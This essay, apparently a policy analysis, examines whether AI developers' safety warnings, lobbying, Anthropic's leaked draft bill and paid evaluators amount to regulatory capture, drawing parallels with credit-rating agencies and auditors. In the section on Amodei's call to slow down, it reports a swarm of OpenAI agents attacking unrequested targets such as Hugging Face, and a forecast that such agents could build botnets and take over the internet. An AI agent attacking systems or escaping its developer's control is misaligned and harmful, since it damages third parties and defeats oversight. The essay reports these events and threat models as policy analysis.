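When businesses cited their own research papers, 75 of the 117 citations (64%) were to preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review. The share was 49% for civil society groups and under 40% for universities. Tran and colleagues treat this difference as a lead for further study, and preprints are normal in AI research, where every group cited them. Of the research papers that universities cited, 40% were their own, compared with 16% for businesses. These figures contradict Tran and colleagues'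 remark that businesses refer to their own research most often.

These results are evidence against the idea that companies capture AI policy through comments alone. If Wagner's mechanism were at work, business comments on AI should be unusually full of studies and data, but they cite less evidence than comments from any other kind of organisation.

The study does not fully rule out information capture. Wagner complained partly about sheer volume, which a comparison at equal length leaves out, and businesses sent 709 of the 2,664 comments, more than any other group. The researchers excluded extra attachments, so a long technical report sent with a short letter would not have counted. A system card on a company's website might have counted only as a website, and the researchers did not analyse the contents of cited websites. The business group also covers companies of every kind, so a few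 frontier developers could behave quite differently from the average without changing it much.

The study can show even less about private channels. A company that can brief officials in person has less reason to fill a public comment with evidence, so a comment with little evidence could come from a company with little influence or from one with better ways to use its influence. Tran and colleagues believe that industry has an enormous advantage over other groups in lobbying, congressional testimony and the media. They couldn't measure whether any citation changed a rule, because many of the dockets have not led to a rule. Earlier research on comments is mixed. Former officials of the Environmental Protection Agency said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. But in a study of 854 federal rules, about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change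 to the binding text.

Tran and colleagues interpret their results using two roles from *The Honest Broker*, a 2007 book by the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. An issue advocate supports a particular policy and offers evidence that narrows the choice, while an honest broker offers a range of evidence that keeps more options open. Tran and colleagues regard businesses as issue advocates and civil society groups as honest brokers, because civil society groups cite more sources of every type. That seems too generous to civil society, since a campaign group can cite many sources in support of one demand, and the study did not record which policies the commenters wanted.

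The roles of honest broker and issue advocate are more useful for judging particular documents. Anthropic's June 2026 policy paper gave lawmakers more than one option for blocking dangerous models, which goes partway towards acting as an honest broker. A draft bill has to settle on one option, so whoever writes it is an issue advocate. That isn't dishonest, provided legislators don't mistake the bill's wording for a finding from the company's safety tests.

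### Anthropic's draft bill

With the draft bill that Politico published in October 2026, readers can compare a company's warnings unusually closely with the law it proposed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reproduces and disputes a statement by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said that policymakers had wanted to see the June proposals written as a bill, and that his team had drafted one and shared it with a few congressional offices.

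Under the draft, outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess developers' models. A developer could pay its evaluator, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the department. The department would then have to make its own case in federal court, where a judge would decide whether to block the model.

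Most disputes about the draft concern what would count as a catastrophic risk. According to Stanciuc, the danger had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Some invented cases show how this condition would work together with the draft's tests of imminence and size (more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured):

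| Situation | Listed cause? | Large enough? | Imminent? | Could the government seek a block? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A group using the model is days away from releasing a virus that could kill thousands | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tests show that the model could help make such a virus, but officials know of no plot | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Criminals using the model are about to attack hospital networks, with likely losses of $600 million and 40 serious injuries | Yes | No | Yes | No |
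| The model's medical advice is about to injure 200 users seriously | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The model speeds up research on more dangerous models | No | Unclear | Doubtful | No |

The second case matters most for a company that assesses its own models, because it is what safety tests usually find. These tests show what a model could help someone do, but rarely that anyone is about to do it. A model with a 1% yearly chance of enabling an attack that kills 100,000 people would cause an average of 1,000 deaths a year, but the chance of the attack in any given week is only about 1 in 5,000. Cimino said the aim was to let the government seek to block a model with "dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards". The second case fits that description, but a judge who read "imminent" strictly would probably refuse the order.

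As Cimino pointed out, Anthropic took the figures of 50 people and $1 billion from California law, so it did not invent a lenient threshold for the draft. But that law, SB 53, uses catastrophic risk to decide what developers must assess and report, while in the draft the same figures helped decide when the government could stop a model. Setting the threshold too high does less harm in a reporting law, because it only leaves information out of a report. Cimino accepted that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds".

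Lawmakers can also base a definition on warning signs. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill two House members introduced in July 2026, defines a "critical safety incident" by four triggers. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, three of them require no harm. Officials would therefore hear about near misses, although the commentary adds that they could still act only on large events.

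The definition also affects which companies a law reaches. The June paper exempted developers below certain levels of computing power, revenue and research spending. This spares start-ups, which counts against the suspicion that Anthropic designed its proposals to burden small rivals. Kalkar and colleagues object instead that a law centred on catastrophe puts the developers' agenda ahead of more common harms that fall far short of the draft's thresholds. They argue that evaluators would become good at answering developers' questions about models but learn little about, say, how an employer uses AI to screen job applicants.

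Anthropic could reply that other laws deal with everyday harms. The draft left state child-safety and civil-rights laws in place, and Cimino said it also preserved whistleblower laws and liability under state common law. This is a fair answer where such laws work, but not for harms that no law covers yet, such as deskilling.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Cimino said Anthropic wanted courts to be able to block a model quickly in an emergency, as they can act quickly on urgent workplace or chemical hazards. He also called this power "substantial" and wanted protection against its abuse. Hashim reports that the court would have decided every question without deferring to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. It would also have had to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, noticed that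 the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use.

Mowshowitz rejects the comparison with workplace hazards because some mistakes with frontier AI could be permanent. He adds that even in workplace cases a court can issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer. He favors taking a dangerous model down first and letting the developer challenge the decision afterwards.

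The government had given Anthropic such an order in June, making it suspend Fable 5. Even Mowshowitz calls the way this happened "terrible" and ad hoc, so a demand for court review is reasonable. But Anthropic also benefits if the next order is harder to obtain. The draft's wording can't show which consideration mattered more, and both may have favored court review.

The two sides also disagree about what the draft would have done to existing powers. Stanciuc reports that only Commerce, acting through the court, could have suspended a model. Cimino said the draft did not replace the government's other national security powers or its export controls. Calvin thought the draft would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court order against a frontier model.

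Another dispute was over preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Cimino said Anthropic had held since 2024 that Congress should override state AI safety laws only in exchange for a very strong federal standard. He also said some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any bill that did not limit regulation somewhere. The draft would have overridden state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The FRONTIER Act would do much the same, according to Hashim, but Anthropic's draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending models because of catastrophic risk. Cimino conceded that the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to clarify the states' role.

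Hashim points out that under the draft, the Commerce Department could never have set standards for evaluators or decided what counts as a safe model. This limit has had less attention, but it is the hardest part of the draft to reconcile with Anthropic's earlier position. When it endorsed SB 53 in 2025, Anthropic wrote that regulators "should have the ability to update rules as needed". Critics can point to this conflict without guessing at anyone's motives. Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escaped models and automated AI research.

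In his December post, Amodei took responsibility for the mistakes and played down the draft's importance. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), he said that some congressional offices had asked for the text, that his team had gone further than intended, and that he had not read it. 凤凰网 reports that he said the draft was never a serious attempt to pass a bill, and that if it had been, he would have read every word twice, spent weeks in Washington and probably published the text.

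Mowshowitz had already objected in October that people who circulate a bill are showing what they would accept. The draft also matters more than Amodei suggests because congressional offices asked for it, and staff who ask a company for legislative language may well use what they get, whether or not its chief executive has read it. If Amodei hadn't read the text, his lobbying staff had decided how to turn the company's views on risk into a bill.

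Anthropic did not promise to revise the draft until after it leaked. Other developers may have circulated drafts that never leaked, so the episode can't show whether Anthropic asks for weaker rules than its competitors. Not all the critics wanted stricter rules. Some people who replied to Amodei's post accused him of using regulation to control who may build AI and to hold back models that anyone can download.

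### Safety claims and voluntary standards

Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argued in a 2025 paper, *Anti-Regulatory AI*, that safety work can help companies escape oversight. In Tran and colleagues' summary, technical claims about AI safety can redirect oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI companies. For example, a company could announce a danger together with its own method for measuring and containing it. Legislators with no method of their own might see the company's as the responsible answer, and either leave the matter to the company or pass a law requiring it to follow its own rules.

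Several states have made safety frameworks compulsory for large developers. If companies' safety claims mainly kept the law away, those frameworks should have stayed voluntary. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds signs of a consensus among US states and international bodies on requiring developers to adopt and publish them. The dominant stories in the Edinburgh-led study's sample were about innovation and red tape, which suggests that companies have mostly used arguments other than safety to resist regulation. Amodei also says that Anthropic pressed five more states for laws stronger than California's, which a company trying to avoid binding rules would be unlikely to do.

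The evidence better supports a weaker version of the argument, which is that SB 53 turned developers' voluntary practices into law with much of their content unchanged. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it said that the law would formalise practices that it and other developers already followed. It also praised the bill for requiring disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of an earlier one. Developers still write their own frameworks under the law.

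Legislators may have had good reasons to choose this approach, since detailed technical rules for AI could be out of date within a year and a published framework at least gives officials something to hold a company to. Ordinary lobbying might have produced the same result without any safety claims. California's earlier bill failed in 2024 and, by Amodei's account, every large AI company detested it. To show that safety claims produced the result, Yew and Judge would need to know what legislators would have passed if no company had published a framework, and no state provides a clear comparison.

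The draft bill supports them more than the state laws do. Under the bill, federal officials could not have set standards for evaluators, and it would have overridden state laws that might have set them. Developers and the evaluators they hired would have decided what counted as an adequate test, though evaluation itself would have been compulsory.

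## Whether warning of danger serves the companies

When a company assesses its own product, people usually suspect it of understating the danger. AI companies also face the opposite suspicion, that they exaggerate the danger because alarm is good for business. In autumn 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said that the most advanced models were dangerous and needed regulation, while both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Critics who agreed on little else concluded that the warnings served the companies.

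### How alarm could pay

A rule can add to a company's costs and still make it richer. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed how in "Raising Rivals' Costs" (1983). Suppose a new rule costs a company c more for each unit it sells, but costs its rivals more than that, and the market price rises by p as a result. If the company goes on selling q units, its profit changes by

q(p − c),

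which is a gain whenever the price rises by more than the company's own costs.

Suppose audits cost every AI developer $50 million a year. A developer with annual sales of $20 billion pays 0.25% of its revenue. A start-up with sales of $200 million pays 25% and may leave the market. If having fewer competitors lets the large developer raise its prices by 1% without losing customers, it takes in another $200 million a year, which is $150 million more than it pays for the audits.

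Erick Erickson made this argument in *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a column in The Alpena News. He wrote that large companies can easily absorb the fixed cost of audits and start-ups cannot. He also complained that Amodei wanted audits but left out product liability, which would cost Anthropic more because it grows with what a product does.

Businesses can also rely on moral campaigners to justify rules that benefit them. Bruce Yandle, another economist, described this in "Bootleggers and Baptists" (1983). Baptists in the American South campaigned against Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers wanted the same laws because legal shops competed with them, and politicians could please both groups while citing only the Baptists' moral argument. In AI policy, safety campaigners would be the Baptists and large developers the bootleggers. Erickson adds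 that some of the bootleggers pay the Baptists, since Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz have both invested in Anthropic and funded AI safety groups. But both men were funding such groups before Anthropic existed, so the investment can't have been their original reason.

Warnings can bring a company publicity even if no new law follows. A developer that says its model could break into almost any computer is also telling customers how capable the model is. In January 2026, Amodei published a 38-page essay on the danger that superhuman AI would do civilisation-level damage, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Quartz wrote that the essay also read as a "positioning statement". Talk of future catastrophe can also distract officials from harms that are already happening, which might be more expensive for a company to fix.

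### What reassurance is worth

Companies have more ordinary reasons to understate danger. A bank will hesitate to connect its systems to a model whose maker says it might escape human control. A published warning can help someone who later sues, because it shows that the company foresaw the harm, although a clear warning to users can also be a defence. Officials who think a product is safe have less reason to regulate it.

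In June 2026, the government made Anthropic suspend Fable 5. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that anyone betting on AI companies should have seen government intervention coming. In his view, a company that builds something powerful enough to scare people will attract the government's interest.

These incentives apply to different dangers, so they don't simply cancel out. A company has the most to gain from warning of large, future dangers that come from the whole industry, and the most to lose from admitting faults in the product it is selling now. A self-interested developer might therefore exaggerate the chance that some future AI escapes control while playing down how often its current model gives bad medical advice.

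### A resignation and a call to slow down

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that he accused both of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and denied that his fears were a "marketing stunt".

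Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

Having an employee resign and accuse the company of gambling with people's lives would be an unusual way to advertise it. Erickson found it suspicious that *The Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive on the resignation 18 minutes before Coxon's first post. The timing suggests that Coxon spoke to the newspaper beforehand, but not that Anthropic arranged anything. Erickson's point that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for no more than four months is more useful, because it limits how much he could have learned about that company from the inside.

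Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), followed on Saturday 12 September, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

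He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access comparable to an employee's.
- Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators at once, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did the same within a day.

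### The listings and the charge of capture

Anthropic had been preparing for months to sell shares. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft of its S-1, the document a company must file with US regulators before a public share offering. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei was calling for a slower race while winning it, and that his company was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf thought this mattered even if Amodei's concern was genuine, because it bears on who should set the pace.

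David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, was much harsher. Bolt (2026) reported in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* that by 14 September he had asked why companies needed the government's permission to slow down. Sacks then accused the companies of wanting antitrust law suspended so that they could "form a cartel". He also said that METR, the evaluator Amodei had named as an example, was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". He wrote that if the companies insisted on their own regulatory framework, it would show that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

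Companies can answer Sacks's question by saying that a developer that slows down alone loses customers to those that don't. But a business could give the same reason for not raising its prices alone, and competition law forbids businesses to agree to raise prices together. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". An agreement to slow down would look less like a cartel if outsiders set the limit and checked compliance, and if members had no say over prices or new entrants. Sacks has an interest too, since venture capitalists make money from start-ups that might have to follow new rules.

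Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that the discussion had turned to existential risk "once again" at the expense of dangers that exist today (ABC News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026). Her main example was military AI, which already helps to kill people. The article also listed surveillance, the environmental effects of data centres and uncontrolled hacking incidents among the subjects that Silicon Valley would rather avoid.

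The charge of diversion fits some of these subjects better than others. Near the start of his essay, Amodei listed the risks of loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption, and did not mention AI in warfare. But he gave an uncontrolled hacking incident as one of his two reasons for slowing down, and he acknowledged similar, less severe incidents at Anthropic.

Both companies replied to the Associated Press. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. Liz Bourgeois of OpenAI said that her company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. If the pause delayed a product, it is better evidence than Anthropic's calls for regulation, because a company gives up little by calling for regulation.

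### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's public S-1 appeared in the last week of October. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes its risk factors section at length. Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It told investors that the regulation it advocated could slow its growth relative to competitors, and that regulators had used its disclosures as grounds to scrutinize it more closely than less transparent companies. It also said that any safety controversy could badly damage its business, regardless of fault.

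The filing is good evidence that Anthropic thought its own advocacy could hurt its business, which is nearly the opposite of the claim that companies promote safety rules to hurt competitors. But it is no evidence about whether Anthropic expected larger gains from that advocacy. A risk-factor section lists what could go wrong. Investors can sue a company that misleads them by leaving out an important risk, so lawyers include almost everything, and they have no reason to add that a rule might hurt rivals more. In the passage on existential risk, Anthropic also reports other people's concerns without saying how likely it thinks they are.

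Lansing also offers an unflattering explanation of why Amodei agreed with Coxon. A draft S-1 already on file described such dangers, so he could hardly deny them in public. That would explain why he didn't contradict Coxon, but not why he went on to propose limits on his own industry.

In November, Amodei outlined possible legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building ever better AI with little human involvement), and a slower pace at the frontier. He opposed a pause, which he considered infeasible and undesirable. Terry (2026) described the reception outside Anthropic as chilly in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

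The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a signed statement against Anthropic on 18 November, the day before the company's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says that Anthropic "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". According to *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026), the center accused Anthropic of warning about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, of dropping its unilateral pause commitments in February, and of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

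If the charge about investors is accurate, it supports the publicity theory better than anything else that autumn, because the company would have been using the same prospect as both a warning and a selling point. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86*, the center's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). A reputation that added only 1% to that valuation would have been worth $15 billion. Nobody can measure how investors reacted to the September warnings, though, because the shares were not yet trading.

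### What the companies did about bills

Sacks accused Anthropic of wanting rules that would burden smaller companies, while the Center for AI Safety accused it of wanting rules too weak to restrain any company, including Anthropic. Both could be right, since a selfish company would ideally want a law that is strict where its rivals are weak and lenient where it is weak. The companies' positions on actual bills are a better test of these accusations than their speeches.

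The Future of Life Institute compiled many of these positions up to July 2025, partly from the companies' letters to officials. The table adds later positions on SB 53 and Anthropic's 2026 draft bill. A dash means the institute listed no position, though the company may still have lobbied in private.

| Company | SB 1047 (California, 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | Federal preemption of state AI laws |
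|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Raised objections, helped to soften the bill, then gave it cautious support | Endorsed it | — | Opposed it in 2025; drafted a bill in 2026 that would override some state laws |
| OpenAI | Opposed it | Asked the governor to accept compliance with federal or EU arrangements instead | — | Supported it in 2025 |
| Google | Opposed it | — | Industry groups with ties to Google opposed it | Supported it in 2025 |
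| Meta | Opposed it | — | Industry groups with ties to Meta opposed it | Supported it in 2025 |

Lansing writes that Anthropic "publicly opposed" SB 1047 but omits that, after legislators amended the bill, Amodei told the governor in a letter that its "benefits likely outweigh its costs". The governor then vetoed the bill.

OpenAI, Google and Meta have opposed strict rules on large models, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that large developers welcome heavy regulation because it hurts small ones. All three opposed SB 1047, which was aimed at the biggest models. They said it would stifle innovation, and OpenAI added that it might drive advanced research abroad. In 2022 and 2023, they had also lobbied to keep general-purpose models out of the strictest category of the EU's AI Act or to limit the duties on them. This behavior is consistent with the companies gaining more from light rules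 than from the costs that heavy rules would impose on their rivals.

OpenAI's record also suggests that a company's general warnings are a poor guide to which rules it will accept. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for a system of licences for powerful models. That year OpenAI also lobbied EU officials to delay transparency requirements, limit liability, and spare models such as GPT-4 from strict duties unless someone adapted them for a particular use. A company can defend both positions, since licensing the most dangerous future models is compatible with placing few duties on current ones.

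Elon Musk, who ran the rival developer xAI, publicly supported SB 1047. xAI trailed the leading developers at the time and might have benefited if the law had slowed them. But Musk also said he had advocated AI regulation for more than 20 years, and commercial advantage can't explain his advocacy for most of that time.

Anthropic changed position most visibly on preemption. In 2025 Amodei argued that states should keep the authority to set transparency and safety standards, and Anthropic lobbied against a federal measure to override those standards. Its 2026 draft bill would have overridden some state standards in return for a federal one, so the main issue is how strong the federal standard was. Hashim judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

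### Whether the rules would bind the companies that backed them

SB 53 added little work for Anthropic, which already published most of what the law required, and more for developers that published less. It is therefore the bill that best fits Salop and Scheffman's theory, though the advantage must be small. Writing risk reports costs very little compared with training a frontier model, and a rival with billions to spend won't leave the market because of that expense.

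The draft bill could have had larger effects. Sacks objected to the bill's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations in a post on 17 October, quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He thought some of the bill's ideas were reasonable for true frontier companies, but predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". A fixed threshold does reach more companies as computing gets cheaper. If the price halved every two years, a training run that costs $40 million today would cost $5 million in six years. The revenue and spending thresholds in Anthropic's June paper would address much of this objection.

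Amodei's later proposals are harder to classify, because the effect of a speed limit depends on its design. If rivals trail the leading company by six months of progress and a limit halves everyone's pace, they need a year to reach the leader's current position, so its advantage lasts twice as long. If only the most advanced models have to wait, rivals keep moving at full speed and catch up. Backing this second kind of limit would go against the leader's commercial interest, but backing an equal slowdown might not.

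Embedded evaluators are a clearer case, because Anthropic accepted them before any law obliged its competitors to. Volunteering can't have raised its rivals' costs, though Anthropic may have hoped it would help its reputation. Yet earlier in the year it had dropped its promise to pause, as The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) noted when Coxon resigned. A sincere company might drop such a promise because stopping alone would only let less careful rivals take over. A selfish company would also rather have limits that bind everybody than a promise that binds only itself.

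### Warnings that came before the money, and from other people

Amodei's concern about AI's risks predates the share offering. He worked on a research paper about them in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed, and he warned the US Senate in July 2023. His January 2026 essay came out months before the draft S-1. This timing is strong evidence against the idea that he invented the danger to sell shares. It is weaker evidence about why he spoke out in September, because the OpenAI incident and preparations for the listing both happened that summer.

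Other people without a comparable stake also warn of the danger. In May 2023 the same Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that said reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority. Altman and Amodei signed it, and so did Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google so that he could speak freely, and Yoshua Bengio, a university professor. The warning therefore doesn't depend on the testimony of people selling AI, though Hinton and Bengio's agreement doesn't prove that the danger is real.

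The 2026 statement had more than 1,000 signers, but it is weaker evidence on this point because people who agreed about Anthropic's conduct could sign it without agreeing about how dangerous AI is. The signers included Nate Soares, who has argued for years that superintelligence could kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. The center also has a secondary interest, because its work depends on donors who take AI risk seriously.

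Outside evidence supports some of Amodei's claims better than others. The cyberattacks happened and affected companies other than OpenAI, and Amodei relied on METR's investigation to describe the agents' behaviour. Sacks disputes METR's independence, but OpenAI announced the break-in itself, and it had nothing obvious to gain from admitting that it had lost control of its agents. The claim that AI is speeding up AI research rests more on what the companies say about their own work, which outsiders can't easily check. The botnet forecast is an extrapolation that no test had confirmed. The call to slow down depends heavily on these last two claims, which have the least outside support.

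### Motive and truth

In most of these episodes, sincere fear and commercial interest would have led to the same behaviour. A frightened executive would call for limits on all developers, and so would one who wanted to protect a lead. Internal documents might help to distinguish the motives, as they did with the tobacco companies, but one person can have both and not know which was decisive. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, described Anthropic as a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". He didn't accuse it of faking its concern, and his description would be consistent with complete sincerity.

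Proving the motive would not show whether the warning was true. A warning deserves less weight when the assessor has an interest in alarm, but in the earlier example a warning from such an assessor still raised the estimated chance of danger from one in five to one in three. Legislators can learn more by checking the claim than by studying the person who made it. The deadline for Amodei's botnet forecast falls between March and September 2027, and security researchers will be able to judge by then whether AI agents have the abilities he described.

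## Paying the evaluator: credit ratings and AI audits

Outsiders need access to an AI developer to check its claims about its models. The developer has to grant that access, and sometimes it pays for the work too. Credit rating agencies have also taken payment from the companies they rate since the 1970s. Before the 2008 financial crisis, they gave their top rating to tens of thousands of mortgage securities, many of which later failed. Economists have studied how much this payment arrangement was to blame.

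### How borrowers came to pay for their own ratings

A bond is a loan that investors can trade. A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely the borrower, called the issuer, is to repay it in full and on time. Standard & Poor's (S&P) grades run from AAA down through AA, A and BBB to D, for default. Investors accept less interest on a bond with a better grade. On a $1 billion bond, an interest rate lower by a quarter of a percentage point saves the issuer $2.5 million a year.

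John Moody began selling ratings of railroad bonds in 1909, in a manual bought by investors, who stood to lose money if his ratings were too generous. In the early 1970s the agencies started charging issuers instead, an arrangement known as issuer-pays. Moody's switched in 1970, and S&P switched for corporate bonds in 1974. In a 2010 history of the industry, the economist Lawrence White lists several possible reasons for the change. Photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share one subscription. The Penn Central railroad had also defaulted in 1970, which frightened investors and may have made issuers more willing to pay for ratings that would reassure them.

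By then the law had made ratings hard to do without. In 1936 US regulators barred banks from holding bonds that "recognized rating manuals" considered speculative, and insurance regulators later adopted similar rules. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tied the capital that brokers had to hold to ratings from agencies it recognised, at first only Moody's, S&P and Fitch. Investors bound by such rules had to follow the ratings even if they thought the agency's work was poor. The law professor Frank Partnoy has argued that the agencies were selling "regulatory licences" as much as information.

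### What happened when S&P changed its payer

Moody's began charging bond issuers instead of investors four years before S&P did. "Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?" (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, uses that gap to test whether the payer affects the grade. It compares the grades the two agencies gave to the same corporate bonds in the 1970s. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's grades were lower. After S&P began charging issuers too, its grades rose and the difference disappeared. Moody's serves as a control, because a change in the economy should have affected both agencies' grades.

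S&P's grades rose only for bonds on which it could expect higher fees, or whose issuers had weaker credit and so more need of a favorable grade. That pattern would be hard to explain if S&P had simply improved its methods in 1974.

The study can't show which set of grades was more accurate. S&P may have been too strict when it worked for investors, who might rather get a false warning than miss a true one. But the study is unusually clean evidence that an evaluator's grades can change with who pays, even when the thing being judged stays the same.

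### Shopping for a grade

The mortgage securities of the 2000s gave issuers more room to influence their grades. A bank would pool, say, $1 billion of home loans and sell investors slices of the repayments. The bottom slices took the first losses. If they added up to $200 million, buyers of the top $800 million lost nothing until losses exceeded 20% of the pool. A rating agency decided how large the bottom slices had to be for the top slice to be rated AAA. If it accepted 15% instead of 20%, the bank could sell another $50 million at the AAA price.

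Kalkar and colleagues report that, afterward, a bank that didn't get AAA from one agency would go to another that would give it. This can inflate ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose the right cushion is 20%, and three agencies each make an honest estimate that could fall anywhere between 10% and 30%. A bank that sees all three and hires the agency with the lowest estimate will get a cushion of 15% on average. If the estimates could fall only between 18% and 22%, the lowest would average 19%. In Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp's 2009 model, this ratings shopping does more damage when assets are complex and honest raters disagree more.

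John Griffin and Dragon Yongjun Tang found signs that at least one agency went beyond honest disagreement. Their paper "Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?" (2012) examined 916 collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), securities that repackage other debts, including slices of mortgage securities. It compared the share of each CDO that a leading agency's main model supported rating AAA with the share the agency approved. The agency frequently adjusted the share upwards, and the usual features of a deal did little to explain when. The biggest adjustments tended to go to CDOs with a small AAA share under the model.

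Agencies later downgraded the CDOs that had received large adjustments more severely than the rest. Raters are supposed to use judgment, since a model can miss good features of a deal, but if the adjustments had reflected such features, these CDOs should have held up as well as the others. Griffin and Tang also found that, before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's own default standard for AA.

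The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, reported in 2011 that Moody's had rated nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities AAA between 2000 and 2007. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. Its revenue from rating complex products like these had grown from $199 million in 2000 to $887 million in 2006, or 44% of the company's total revenue.

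The 83% can't all be due to who paid. House prices fell across the whole country, which the agencies' models had hardly allowed for, and an agency paid by investors might have made the same mistake. Issuers had also been paying for corporate bond ratings for more than 30 years without a comparable collapse. But thousands of companies issue bonds, so an agency doesn't depend much on any one of them, while a small number of banks brought it most of its mortgage business. Jie He, Jun Qian and Philip Strahan found in 2012 that, among mortgage securities issued in the boom years with the same grade, those from large issuers later lost more value than those from small ones. This suggests that agencies rated their biggest customers' securities more leniently.

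### Bias that the evaluator doesn't notice

All of this could have happened without anyone knowingly selling a false grade. Don Moore, Philip Tetlock, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman made that argument about accountants in a 2006 article on auditor independence. Companies choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts. Moore and colleagues argue that an auditor who wants to keep a client gives it the benefit of the doubt on an ambiguous item, then on a slightly less ambiguous one the next year, and sincerely believes each opinion. They call this "moral seduction".

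In an earlier experiment, published in 2002, Bazerman, Moore and George Loewenstein gave 139 professional auditors five ambiguous accounting cases. They asked some to imagine that the company had hired them, and others to imagine that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company were on average 30% more likely to conclude that its accounts followed the rules. The experiment involved no real client or fee, so actual relationships may have stronger effects, although auditors in practice also face lawsuits and review by colleagues.

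An honest auditor's assurance that the fee made no difference is therefore weak evidence that it didn't. But the bias only works when the facts are ambiguous. An auditor can more easily persuade herself that a customer will probably pay than that missing money is in the bank.

Moore and colleagues also pointed to lobbying to explain why such arrangements survive. In 2000 the SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, tried to stop accounting firms from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audited. The firms lobbied Congress, and he settled for a weaker rule. Congress imposed a stricter one in 2002, after the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor had earned more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it.

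### Testing AI models by invitation

Most outside testing of frontier models has happened because the developer agreed to it. Kalkar and colleagues distinguish cases in which a developer only gives an evaluator access from those in which it commissions and pays for the work. METR mostly belongs to the first group. It is a nonprofit funded largely by donations, and in past years it has said that it accepts no payment from developers for evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models.

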